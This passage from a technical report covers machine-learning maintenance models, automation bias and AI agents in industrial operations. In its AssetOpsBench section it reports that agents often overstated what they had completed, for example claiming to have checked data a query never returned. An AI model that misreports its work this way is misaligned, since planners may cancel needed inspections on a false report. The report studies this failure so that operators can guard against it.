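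One scenario simulates a failed sensor whose effects spread. The benchmark first finds the channels most useful for predicting the others and gives them a growing bias, saturation, coarse rounding or a stuck reading. It then adds a delayed and fading version of the error to related channels and deletes some of their readings.

| Forecaster | Average squared error on clean data | Median increase in error in the sensor scenario |
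|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a recurrent neural network | 0.73 | 8% |
| TCN, a convolutional neural network | 0.87 | 57% |
| N-BEATS, the most accurate on clean data | 0.45 | 465% |
| Naive forecast, which repeats the last reading | 1.24 | About 2,100% |
| TimesFM, a large pretrained model | 0.52 | About 10,200% |

In this scenario, the error rose at least tenfold in 347 of 625 combinations of model, data set and severity. It never rose that much in the two scenarios with brief faults. A model's rank on clean data barely predicted its rank in the sensor scenario, with a correlation of 0.055, where 1 would be a perfect match.

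These results show that some models depend far more than others on their latest readings being correct. They don't show how much the models themselves spread an error between channels, because the benchmark had already written the error into the other channels. The naive forecast treats each channel separately, so it can't spread an error, yet its forecast error rose about 22-fold.

The choice between an accurate model and a robust one depends on how often sensors fail. Averaged over all four scenarios, the faulty input raised TimesFM's error to 163 but the LSTM's only to 0.78. At those error levels, the LSTM would have the lower average error if more than about one forecast in 750 used faulty data. This threshold could be very different for a real plant, because Zhao and colleagues constructed the faults instead of taking them from incident records.

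The Munich study seems to suggest the opposite. Two large pretrained models outperformed the others there without retraining, probably partly because they used up to 12 weeks of recent data for each forecast. Zhao and colleagues did not test those two models, but the three pretrained models they tested had the largest average increases in error. Relying on recent data helps when conditions have changed, but it makes forecasts worse when those data are wrong.

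#### Running without a bad sensor

An operator can design the model to work when a sensor is missing. Chesterman and colleagues give theirs two inputs, the readings and a list of which readings to ignore. During training, software hides half of the readings at random, so the model learns to estimate the temperatures from the rest. When a sensor fails in service, an engineer marks it as unreliable and the model runs without it. Chesterman and colleagues tested the method on data from four offshore wind farms with 136 turbines, using 12 real sensor failures from three of the farms, and report that it still predicted component failures accurately. An expert or another program must identify the bad sensor first.

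### Retraining on records the model has altered

Once crews start acting on a model's alarms, the maintenance log no longer shows what would have happened without the repairs. Suppose 100 of a company's pumps are developing faults. The model flags 80, and crews repair them before they break down. The other 20 fail, and only those are logged as failures. If developers retrain the model on logged failures and treat every other pump as healthy, it learns that the warning signs in the 80 repaired pumps are harmless.

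The log also makes the old model look useless. It lists 80 alarms with no failure afterwards and 20 failures with no alarm beforehand, so both precision and recall appear to be zero. The retrained model would score much better on the same log, so a developer might install it. If it caught 80% of the faults that the old model would miss and none of the others, it would catch only 16 of the next 100 faults, and breakdowns would rise from 20 to 84. The visible sign would be that alarms for a familiar kind of fault stop after an update and breakdowns of that kind return.

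#### Recording the condition of removed parts

The most direct remedy is to open the flagged bearings that crews replace and record their condition, as with the scrapped axle bearings discussed earlier. Each record should include the date of the alarm. Inspection then confirms the 80 repairs as real faults and the unnecessary replacements as false alarms. A work order marked only "bearing replaced" does not distinguish the two.

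#### Inspecting equipment the model did not flag

After installation, technicians should continue to inspect unflagged pumps at random, as they did in the trial. If they inspect 50 of 900 unflagged pumps and find one fault, the best estimate is 18 missed faults among the 900, but the true number could plausibly be up to about 95. If they inspect 200 and find four, the estimate is the same but the plausible range narrows to between 5 and 45. The company can spread these inspections over the year and do them when a pump is already open for other work, as long as it still chooses the pumps at random.

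Random inspections also produce records that don't depend on the model's decisions. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) used randomness for a similar purpose in a search engine. They proposed adding small random changes to a model's predictions and checking whether its later predictions change as a result. If the later predictions do change, the model is affecting its own future data.

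#### Keeping unfinished lifetimes in the statistics

When a part is removed in working order, its record shows only a minimum life. Statisticians call such records censored. According to *SurvCF(t)* (2026), a study of predictive maintenance, treating censored records as failures, or discarding them, wastes data and biases the estimates.

Suppose a depot has records of 100 bearings. Twenty failed after an average of 200,000 kilometres, and crews removed the other 80 in working order at 300,000. Average life appears to be 200,000 kilometres if analysts discard the 80, and 280,000 if they count the removals as failures. If the failure rate is constant, the correct calculation divides the total distance, 28 million kilometres, by the 20 failures, which gives one failure per 1.4 million kilometres. If bearings fail more often as they wear, analysts still need all 100 records, but should use a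 survival model that accounts for age.

Even this calculation goes wrong if crews removed the bearings because of the model's alarms. Standard survival methods assume that a removed part was no more likely to fail soon than a similar part left in service. A good model flags parts that are about to fail, so these methods overestimate how long parts last. Analysts can correct for this using the records of each part's condition, for example by treating a badly cracked bearing as one that would have failed within weeks.

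Repairs also cause problems, because a repaired machine is neither new nor in its earlier condition. *System-Level Predictive Maintenance* notes that the time from an early reading to a failure is misleading if a crew worked on the machine in between. At a minimum, the training data should include the date and type of every repair.

*Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) tries to estimate the effect of maintenance by predicting how many failures and overhauls each machine would have at different maintenance frequencies. Its method then selects the frequency with the lowest expected cost. This requires records of similar machines that received different amounts of maintenance, and a company that has always followed its model's recommendations may have few of them.

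### Falsified sensor data

An intruder with access to a plant's network might change sensor readings to hide a problem or provoke a wrong response. Unlike a faulty sensor, an intruder can choose false values that look normal. Technicians may notice the tampering when the readings on a screen differ from those on a local gauge.

Studies on test systems suggest that operators should not rely on learned detectors to catch this. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) tested detectors on standard simulated grids with 14 to 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The learned detectors could not reliably identify falsified measurements designed to resemble normal ones. One hardly responded, while another flagged the wrong period and raised many false alarms. The paper's own detector, which uses the known layout of the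 grid, did better, although its designers chose the comparison. In water systems, the neural networks tested on the SWaT testbed had an F1 of only 0.42.

Reducing false alarms makes falsified data harder to detect. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) showed this using a laboratory system of three connected water tanks. A stricter limit on false alarms made the detector less sensitive, so falsified data could push the tanks further from their proper state without being detected.

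A detection rate from such a test applies only to the kinds of falsification it included. An intruder, unlike a worn bearing, can change tactics to avoid a detector. The operator therefore needs some evidence from sources the intruder can't alter, such as local gauges, manual readings and protective trips whose sensors are not on the plant network. The operator should also keep data from any suspicious period out of the training set until engineers have explained it, or the next version of the model may learn to accept the false readings.

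### A monitoring routine

#### Checking the inputs

Input checks give the quickest warning because they don't require a fault to occur first. Software can check every few minutes that readings are recent, within the sensor's range and not suspiciously flat. Each day it can compare related sensors and test physical balances, such as whether the water entering a pipe matches the water leaving it. Each month an engineer can compare the range of operating conditions with the range in the training data.

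He et al. separately monitor a model's error in reproducing its own inputs, which rises when the inputs are unfamiliar, and its forecast error, which can rise even when the inputs look ordinary. An operator who records both has a better idea of whether to first check the sensors and operating conditions or look for a change in the equipment.

#### Measuring error on confirmed cases

The operator should keep a list of every fault that an inspection, repair or breakdown has confirmed, and note whether the model raised an alarm in time. The list should also include confirmed false alarms. As in the acceptance report, the operator should give the results for each kind of fault separately.

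Confirmed cases accumulate slowly, at about six a year for the 200 pumps in the earlier trial. The company can add planned tests in which a technician feeds a recorded fault into the system. These tests check whether the alarm still works for that recording, but not whether the model can recognise a new fault.

#### Updating in stages

The operator should test each update on stored data before putting it into service. In the 200-pump trial, the model raised 40 false alarms in a year. If the new version raises 80 on the same records, the operator can reject it. The stored data should include confirmed faults from every season and from before the first model went into service. These show whether retraining has made the model worse under old conditions or caused it to miss faults that crews used to repair. The developers must not use these test cases for training.

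The operator can then run the new version beside the old one on a few pumps before extending it to the rest. Three months on 20 pumps would produce only about one false alarm at the normal rate, which is too few to show much about accuracy. The trial is meant to find practical faults, such as wrong units, missing channels or software that crashes. Installing an update everywhere at once removes the chance to catch such faults on a few machines first, as happened in 2024 with the security company CrowdStrike's faulty update to conventional software.

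#### Rolling back

To restore the previous version, the operator needs the old alarm threshold, the software that prepared the inputs and the sensor settings the model was designed to work with, as well as the old model file. Staff should practise restoring all of these before they need to.

Rolling back helps when the update caused the problem, but it may not help when the equipment has changed, because the old version may be just as wrong about a new pump. In that case the operator should use the fallback until a model has passed its tests on the new equipment. After any switch-off, someone also has to restore the inspections that the faulty version cancelled.

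#### Deciding when to switch the model off

A rule based on measured performance has to allow for chance. Suppose a model found 80% of faults in testing, and the operator later reviews the last ten confirmed faults.

| Switch off after | Chance of switching off a model that still finds 80% | Chance of switching off a model that now finds 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more misses | 32% | 95% |
| Five or more misses | 3% | 62% |

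The stricter rule is reasonable if the operator would lose little by switching from a good model to the fallback. But at six faults a year, ten cases take about 20 months to collect, which is too long to wait if the model has failed completely. The operator therefore also needs rules for stopping sooner. It could stop using the model for a pump as soon as an essential sensor fails its checks, and for all similar pumps after the model misses one dangerous fault that it should have recognised.

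The operator can limit the model's role before switching it off. After three missed faults in ten, for example, it could restore all cancelled inspections and use the model's output only as advice. After five, it could remove the output from the planners' screens but keep recording the model's scores so that engineers can look for the cause. The model should return to service only after it passes the original acceptance test again, with the missed faults added.

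## Dividing the work between operators, models and AI agents

An operator can switch from a faulty model to manual work only if somebody notices that the model is wrong and staff can still do the job without it. Either condition can fail, because people who work with automation tend to follow wrong recommendations, take the absence of an alarm as proof that the equipment is safe, and lose the skill to work unaided.

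### Following a wrong recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output and discount evidence against it. One of the clearest measurements comes from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

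Other studies found much smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback reduced the accuracy of people reading X-rays by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points, so people would still benefit from a system that was usually right. The participants answered before they saw the feedback, which may be one reason they were better at resisting wrong feedback.

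Much of the other evidence on automation bias comes from people with little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the tasks and no knowledge of them. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. However, Dratsch's radiologists showed the bias even though they were experts at a familiar task, so a utility shouldn't assume that experience will protect its engineers.

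The design of the software also affects whether people correct AI mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one if doing so took extra effort. So if maintenance software lets planners approve an AI-suggested work order with one click but requires a written explanation to reject it, they are more likely to approve a wrong one.

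### An experiment in a simulated control room

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested different kinds of support on a simulator of a formaldehyde plant, and analysed results from 87 of the 92 people recruited. Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, so the results apply better to new operators than to experienced ones.

One group worked with unfiltered alarms and paper procedures. A second had a system that prioritised important alarms, and a third also had procedures on screen. The fourth had all of this plus an AI system that detected the fault early and described its likely consequences and recovery steps. Each participant handled failures of the pressure control, nitrogen supply and temperature control. The temperature fault was the hardest because it produced a flood of alarms and participants had to keep the reactor from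 overheating for 18 minutes.

Participants with the AI system reacted and recovered faster in the two easier scenarios. In the alarm flood, the only clear difference was that they acknowledged more alarms. Their error rate did not differ reliably from that of the group without AI (p = 0.18), but each group had only 21 people. With groups this small, even a drop in the error rate from 50% to 30% would go undetected about three times in four.

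Prioritising the alarms reduced errors during the alarm flood (p = 0.034). The study doesn't give an effect size, but that p-value implies a moderate correlation of about 0.3 between having prioritised alarms and avoiding an error. Amazu and colleagues ran about 30 tests on this pair of groups, so one or two would probably have fallen below 0.05 by chance. The result is more credible because the group with prioritised alarms also kept the reactor under control for longer.

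This matters for alarm fatigue, in which people respond less carefully as alarms pile up, especially false ones. An operator with too many alarms may gain more from sorting them than from AI advice. The experiment did not include wrong advice, so it can't show how often control-room staff would follow wrong advice.

### Taking silence as proof of safety

People can also miss a problem because the system has not flagged it. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people using a very reliable but imperfect automated aid missed 55% of the events it failed to report, and performed worse than people who had no aid. Experiments on wrong advice don't always test for this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared the US Military Academy with the general public, measured only how often people followed incorrect advice.

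#### The control room on 14 August 2003

The best-known example in infrastructure is the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report*. It began in northern Ohio, in the area of the utility FirstEnergy. The software that failed was conventional and did not use machine learning.

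Staff at FirstEnergy and at MISO, the regional coordinator, should have foreseen the trouble. FirstEnergy's operators relied on alarms for lines that had disconnected or were carrying too much power. MISO used a state estimator, a program that calculates voltages and power flows from measurements and a model of the network. Another program used those results to simulate the loss of further lines and generators.

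The task force's chapter *How and Why the Blackout Began* gives the sequence.

| Time | Event | What staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator gives a bad result because its data on one line are out of date | An analyst corrects the data but forgets to turn the automatic runs back on |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls | The control room does not realise that alarms have stopped |
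| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility phones about a line that has briefly disconnected | FirstEnergy's operators have no alarm or record of it |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | FirstEnergy's main server fails, then its backup | The system pages the computer staff, but nobody tells the operators |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and disconnects | The operators receive no alarm |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server | Their checks show every process running, but the alarms are still frozen |
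| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working | Three major lines are now out |
| 16:06 | Another major line disconnects and the cascade begins | MISO's tools have been fully working for two minutes |

The stalled alarm program moved to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. The operators still had screens, but these sometimes took 59 seconds to update instead of the usual one to three. Some paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading. When other companies phoned with signs of trouble, the operators relied on their own outdated information and discounted the warnings.

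MISO's analyst had gone to lunch thinking the state estimator was back to normal. At about 14:40, staff discovered that it was not running automatically. It then failed again because it had no record that another line had disconnected. A MISO operator mistakenly said this line was in service, and the error took until about 15:29 to resolve.

Working alarms would have given FirstEnergy time to act. After the line failed at 15:05, industry rules required it to return its network to a secure state within 30 minutes. By about 15:46, when staff had begun to realise the danger, the only remedy was to cut off at least 1,500 to 2,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron. That was 12% to 21% of its total load, and even this might have been too late.

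NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the body responsible for grid reliability standards, partly blames the operators for not recognising that their alarm system had failed, although no new alarms had arrived for more than 90 minutes. The task force puts more weight on FirstEnergy's lack of procedures for telling operators the state of their tools and for testing those tools after a repair. The task force's explanation is more useful to other companies, because they can write such procedures but can't rely on staff to notice missing alarms during a busy afternoon.

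#### Why a learned monitor is harder to check

Silence from a machine-learning monitor is even harder to interpret. Suppose a control room receives an alarm every five minutes on average, at random times. A silence of 23 minutes would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so an attentive operator could suspect a fault within half an hour. The pump model in the earlier trial raised 40 false alarms a year and had about six real faults to find, so it would raise an alarm about every eight days. Staff would have to wait more than five weeks for an equally suspicious silence. Reducing false alarms makes this problem worse because it lengthens the normal gaps between alarms.

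A learned monitor can also miss a fault while it is running, because conditions have drifted or the fault was not in its training data. Checking that the server is on and data are arriving would not reveal this. Such checks were inadequate after FirstEnergy's restart, when every expected process was running but the alarms remained frozen. A planned test with a recorded fault, as described earlier, is a better check if staff confirm that the alarm reaches the operator's screen. The operator should also repeat the test after every repair or update.

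### Losing the skill to work without the system

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may lack the knowledge to interpret its output or work out what has gone wrong. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* summarises older aviation research, which found that automation weakened operators' skills through disuse and left them to monitor equipment, a task that people do poorly. It also cites a study in which students did better while practising with generative AI, but then scored 17% worse in an exam without it than students who had never used it. The study tested how well students learned a skill, so it doesn't show how quickly an experienced technician would lose one.

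Technicians can get far less practice when a model does most of the diagnosis. Suppose ten technicians diagnose 200 pump faults a year, or 20 each. If a model takes over 90% of the diagnoses, each technician is left with two a year. These are likely to be the hardest cases, because the model handles the easy ones, so technicians have to diagnose harder faults with less practice.

A company can preserve some of its technicians' practice at diagnosis by hiding the model's diagnosis in a random fifth of cases until a technician has recorded their own. In this example, each technician would get about four extra cases a year. The company could also measure how often technicians and the model disagree, then inspect the pump to find out who was right. It should leave urgent alarms visible so that the exercise doesn't delay a repair.

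### Language models and agents at work

A language model can answer a technician's question about a manual. An AI agent uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of steps, such as retrieving sensor data, running an anomaly detector and writing a work order.

#### Nuclear plants and power grids

The best-documented nuclear use of AI is a search tool, Atomic Canyon's Neutron Enterprise, which the Diablo Canyon plant in California installed in November 2024. World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* (2024) reports that it was said to be the first generative AI system installed on site at a US nuclear plant. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) says the tool was then helping workers navigate technical documents.

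According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a problem with a single valve at the plant led to an investigation that took 181 working days and pulled staff away from their regular duties. Staff wanted a tool that would let them type in the name of a valve and get its entire history. A general-purpose model may not do this well. Utility Dive reports that Atomic Canyon's early attempts with such models failed because the models handled nuclear terminology poorly, so the company trained its own. The system runs on computers at the plant.

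Atomic Canyon has since launched a virtual assistant called NIVA that covers knowledge from across the US nuclear industry. The company says in World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* that Neutron is connected to a plant's own procedures, maintenance history and engineering records.

None of these tools is described as having authority over equipment. On the NRC's scale, a document search is at Level 1 if it supports decisions that can't affect safety, but closer to Level 2 if an engineer uses it to decide whether a safety valve needs repair. The engineer can check the documents that the search returns, but won't see a report that it misses, so a valve that has failed before can appear to have a clean record.

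According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, predictive machine learning in power grids and other operational technology typically runs close to the equipment and in local control systems, while language models typically run on business networks, sometimes with data exported from the plant. This describes typical practice and doesn't show how many control rooms follow it. Suppliers are also building AI into products that operators use, including models that predict changes in grid frequency. A supplier's update could add a language model to a product that a utility already owns, so the utility's contract should require notice of new AI features.

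#### AssetOpsBench

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an IBM-led benchmark, tests whether AI agents can do industrial maintenance tasks. Its 141 scenarios are based on a data centre's cooling equipment. Agents can use 2.3 million sensor readings, 53 records of how equipment fails and about 4,200 work orders spanning 11 years. Separate agents handle sensor data, failure records, forecasts and work orders, and a coordinating agent combines their results.

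In one scenario, an agent is asked to forecast a chiller's energy use for the coming week. The chiller's recent power readings are all zero because it has been switched off. The correct response is to explain that there isn't enough data for a forecast, so an agent that produces a plausible number fails.

In the main tests, a language model graded each attempt. Four experts checked this method on 40 tasks, and the model's grades agreed with theirs well enough to be useful, though not perfectly.

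| Test | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, choosing each step after seeing the last result | 65% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, working the same way | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, after the designers let agents ask for clarification | 66% |
| Best result when agents planned every step in advance | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, planning every step in advance | 38% |

Planning ahead did worse, probably because an early mistake affected later steps. Two smaller models handled sensor data and failure records fairly well, but one completed only 2 of 36 work-order tasks and the other only 7. Results also varied with the equipment. In additional tests, agents completed 27% of 15 scenarios about compressor faults on metro trains, but nearly all of 42 scenarios taken from a system in commercial use.

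The language models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores probably understate what newer ones can do. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) describes a larger version of the benchmark, with 467 scenarios in six areas. It reports that failures cluster in tasks that require counting across documents, combining several sources or working out how pieces of equipment are connected. A planner might need all three to find out how often a pump's seal has failed and what depends on that pump.

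The types of error may be more informative than the scores. In 881 recorded attempts, Patel and colleagues found 160 cases in which an agent failed to recover properly from an error and 122 in which it overstated what it had completed. Agents failed to ask for clarification about 10% of the time. Overstated completion is especially dangerous in maintenance. If an agent reports that it has checked a bearing's temperature history when the query returned nothing, the planner may cancel an inspection. The software should therefore show the readings the agent retrieved along with its summary.

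### Deciding what an agent may do alone

The main argument for letting agents act is speed. An agent can open an alert within seconds, at any hour, without finishing another task first. The lone analyst at Norfolk Southern who missed the alert from Salem was dealing with three other trains. An agent could at least have sent the alert to someone else when the analyst didn't respond, although a simple programmed rule could have done that too.

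Agents could also help where skilled staff are scarce. If engineers each spend two hours a day searching for documents and an agent halves that time, a team of eight gains eight hours of work a day. If each engineer then has to spend 40 minutes of the saved hour checking everything the agent writes, the team gains less than three hours.

The main argument against this is the warning from CISA and ASD's ACSC, quoted earlier, that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions because they can make things up. The agencies mean physical safety, so the warning covers a decision to postpone work on a pressure-relief valve but not the wording of a routine report. They also note that language models usually have randomness built in, so the same question can produce different answers. This makes a single test a less reliable guide to how an agent will behave in service. Linking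 automated actions closely together can also let one error set off a series of others.

Operators can heed the warning and still use agents for some maintenance work. Cancelling an inspection can do much more harm than adding one, so an agent can have more freedom to add checks than to remove them. One possible division of the work is below.

| Task | What the agent may do | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
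| Find a procedure or an earlier repair | Search and link to the original document | Opens the document before relying on it |
| Respond to an alarm | Gather readings, suggest causes and request an inspection, up to a daily limit | Inspects the equipment and confirms the fault |
| Write a work order | Prepare a draft | Checks the part, the evidence and the isolation steps that make the job safe |
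| Postpone an inspection or close a work order | Nothing without approval | Decides from the readings and the condition of the equipment |
| Change an alarm limit or operate equipment | Nothing | Uses the existing control system and procedures |

Without the daily limit, an agent could request hundreds of inspections, using up the crew's time and delaying urgent work. As with other models, the maintenance system's permissions should enforce these limits, because the agent may fail to follow an instruction in its prompt.

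### Whether human approval is a real check

Requiring a person's approval reduces errors only if that person can recognise a bad proposal. If 5% of an agent's proposals were wrong, and approvers corrected them as often as the radiologists in Dratsch's study did, about 4% of actions would still be wrong with inexperienced approvers and 2.7% with very experienced ones. Maintenance staff might do better or worse, but an operator has no reason to assume that approval removes nearly all errors.

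Lack of time makes approval weaker still. Suppose an agent writes 60 work orders during a shift and a planner has two hours to review them. If comparing a work order with the sensor data and repair history takes ten minutes, the planner can check only 12 properly. If six of the 60 are wrong and a proper check finds 80% of errors, the planner will catch about one of the six, but all 60 will carry the planner's approval.

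The company could hire more planners or limit the agent to 12 proposals a shift. It could also have the planner focus on the proposals that could do the most harm, such as postponing work on safety equipment, and let the agent request cheap inspections without approval. Accurate records would then show which proposals nobody had checked.

The approver also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. If an agent in FirstEnergy's control room at 15:10 on the day of the blackout had used the same stale data as the operators, it would have proposed nothing, and approval would have made no difference. If it had used live data from a neighbouring utility and proposed cutting off customers, the operators might have rejected the proposal because their own screens showed no trouble. They could have resolved the conflict by phoning that utility, if the procedure had required the call and left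 enough time for it.

For each decision, the operator can compare the time available with the time a proper check takes. If a bearing will last another month, a planner has time to examine the evidence. If a network must return to a secure state within 30 minutes, there may be time for only one phone call before a decision. A short circuit leaves no time for approval, so conventional protection must keep disconnecting the line automatically.

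The procedure must also specify what happens if nobody responds. If the software carries out a proposal after five minutes without an answer, a busy operator approves it by doing nothing. For maintenance, the safer default is usually to keep existing inspections and pass the proposal to another person. For urgent faults, the default should be an action that engineers have tested.

An operator can measure how often its approvers catch errors by mixing known errors into their normal work. For example, it could insert 20 wrong work orders over several months, some during busy shifts, and have a supervisor remove any that planners approve before a crew acts on them. If planners reject 16, the best estimate is that they catch 80% of such errors, with a plausible range of about 56% to 94%. If they catch most errors on quiet days but few on busy ones, the agent should make fewer proposals, or lose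 some of its permissions, at busy times.

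## Planning spare parts, crews and emergency reserves with AI

A planner can check a proposed pump repair by inspecting the pump, but may not notice an error in a stock level until the parts run out. An optimiser often calculates stock levels from a forecast.

### From a forecast to a stock level

Suppose a utility averages one small transformer failure a quarter, and a factory restocks the utility's spares at the start of each quarter. If the failures are independent, the number per quarter follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of exactly k failures in a quarter is e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ ÷ k!, where m is the average per quarter, here one.

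The optimiser evaluates each spare separately. Suppose keeping a spare costs $5,000 a quarter, and not having one when a transformer fails costs $300,000. Another spare is worth keeping only if the chance of needing it that quarter is above 5,000 ÷ 300,000, or about 1.7%.

| Spare | Chance of needing it with a mean of one failure | Chance with a mean of three |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 8.0% | 58% |
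| Fourth | 1.9% | 35% |
| Fifth | 0.4% | 18% |
| Sixth | 0.06% | 8.4% |
| Seventh | 0.01% | 3.4% |
| Eighth | 0.001% | 1.2% |

With a mean of one, the optimiser stocks four spares, and the utility runs short in 0.4% of quarters, or about once in 68 years. If a heat wave raises the mean to three, four spares are too few in 18% of quarters. The same cost rule would then give a stock of seven, but the optimiser stocks four because its forecast did not include the heat wave.

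A forecast can be misleading even if its long-run average is right. If one summer in five has a heat wave, the average is 1.1 failures a quarter. A Poisson distribution with that mean puts the chance of a shortage at 0.5%, but the true figure is 1.3%, and nearly three-quarters of the shortages occur during heat waves. The plan also depends on delivery time. If the factory takes six months to deliver instead of three, the same four spares must cover an average of two failures, and the chance of a shortage rises from 0.4% to 5%.

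### Why optimisers remove slack

Spare capacity is kept for rare events, so most records show it unused. In this example, there is about a 51% chance that three summers in a row will pass without a heat wave. If they do, there is a 79% chance that the utility will not need its fourth spare in those three years. An analyst with only that data could conclude that keeping the spare had wasted $60,000, but removing it would raise the chance of a shortage in a heat wave to 35%.

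Shortages can also be missing from the data. If crews needed six transformers and the store had four, a log of parts issued records only four. A model trained on that log will underestimate demand in the quarters when the utility ran out.

The same thing happens with rosters. Suppose repair jobs queue for a crew in the same way as the bearing alerts in the earlier example, and take an average of four hours each. If the crew is busy 80% of the time, a new job waits an average of 16 hours. An optimiser that penalises idle hours might raise the crew's busy time to 95%, which would increase the average wait to 76 hours.

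Grid operators hold spare generating capacity to cover forecast errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 200 megawatts, a reserve of 600 megawatts is too small about 0.1% of the time. If the standard deviation on very hot days is 350 megawatts, the same reserve is too small about 4% of the time on those days.

Planners can prevent some of these cuts by giving the optimiser minimum levels of stock, staff and reserves. They should base the minimums on specific emergencies, such as a week of extreme heat with deliveries delayed, rather than on the average forecast, which made the slack look unnecessary. Slack also makes one failure less likely to set off others.

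### When neighbouring utilities order at once

A heat wave usually affects several utilities, which may buy similar forecasts and order parts from the same factories. Suppose ten utilities follow the cost rule above, and each bases its forecast on the number of failures in the latest quarter.

| Quarter | Failures across ten utilities | Spares each utility wants | Transformers ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
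| 1 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 (heat wave) | 30 | 7 | 60 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

Failures triple in the second quarter, but orders rise sixfold, because each utility replaces three transformers and adds three to its stock. Then all ten stop ordering until they have used up the extra spares. If the factory plans the same way, its suppliers may see even larger swings in orders. The tendency of orders to vary more at each step up a supply chain is called the bullwhip effect.

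*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that traces the effect to forecasts that follow recent demand, orders placed in batches, changing prices and rationing. Rationing could make the effect much worse in the transformer example. If the factory can build only 20 transformers a quarter and divides them in proportion to orders, a utility that needs six has a reason to order twelve. The wait also gets longer, so every utility needs more spares to cover it.

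### Language models that place orders

Researchers test AI agents that place orders on the Beer Game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain with a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player decides how much to order and pays for both unsold stock and unfilled orders. Shipments typically take two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

Long and colleagues gave each of the four roles to a language model and ran the 25-week game 30 times with the same customer demand.

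| Agents | Average cost | Cost of the worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on simulated supply chains | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Without any special help, GPT-5 mini's runs cost 33% less on average than those of student teams, and Qwen-3 4B's cost 77% less. These savings imply that the students' average cost was roughly 5,900 to 6,900, so GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than the average student team's. A utility buys its transformers once and can't average the cost over 30 runs, so it has to consider the bad runs as well as the average.

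Even when customers bought exactly four units every week, the agents' orders differed between runs, and the differences grew over time and towards the factory. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". Taking the most common answer from 10 or even 100 attempts at each decision did not help, which suggests that the agents lacked a sound ordering policy and were not just making random mistakes. A spending limit worked better, cutting average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. For a utility, though, a limit tight enough to prevent panic buying could also block a justified order during a heat wave.

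The training that halved Qwen's variation used experience from all four roles to update one shared model. Training a separate model for each role on that role's own costs reduced variation only slightly, and extreme orders remained. Separate utilities and manufacturers are closer to this second case because they rarely share their costs.

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, also found a bullwhip effect among DeepSeek and GPT agents, even though the range of customer demand was fixed and the agents knew it. The variance of orders grew by 74% to 82% along the chain. The mean variance was 29 to 58 for the agents, compared with 1,148 and 8,434 in two studies of human players, but a few extreme human teams account for most of that gap. The median variance was 12 to 23 for the agents and 20 to 31 for people, so the typical agent team was only somewhat steadier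 than the typical human team.

In the same study, two kinds of agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) produced a statistically significant bullwhip effect, while a simple rule that adjusted stock to recent demand did not. This is a good reason to compare any ordering agent with a simple rule before buying the agent.

The two studies disagree about whether sharing stock levels helps. Jiang and colleagues found that orders were steadier when agents could see the other players' stock and backlogs. In Long and colleagues' tests, sharing current customer demand cut costs for every model, but sharing stock levels helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. The models and the rules of the game differed, so a utility would have to test its own agents to learn what information they should share. The evidence so far is that language-model agents can incur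 lower costs than human players but still amplify swings in orders. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier and simulated a single product with no factory breakdowns, so they give little evidence of how agents would buy transformers in an emergency.

### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

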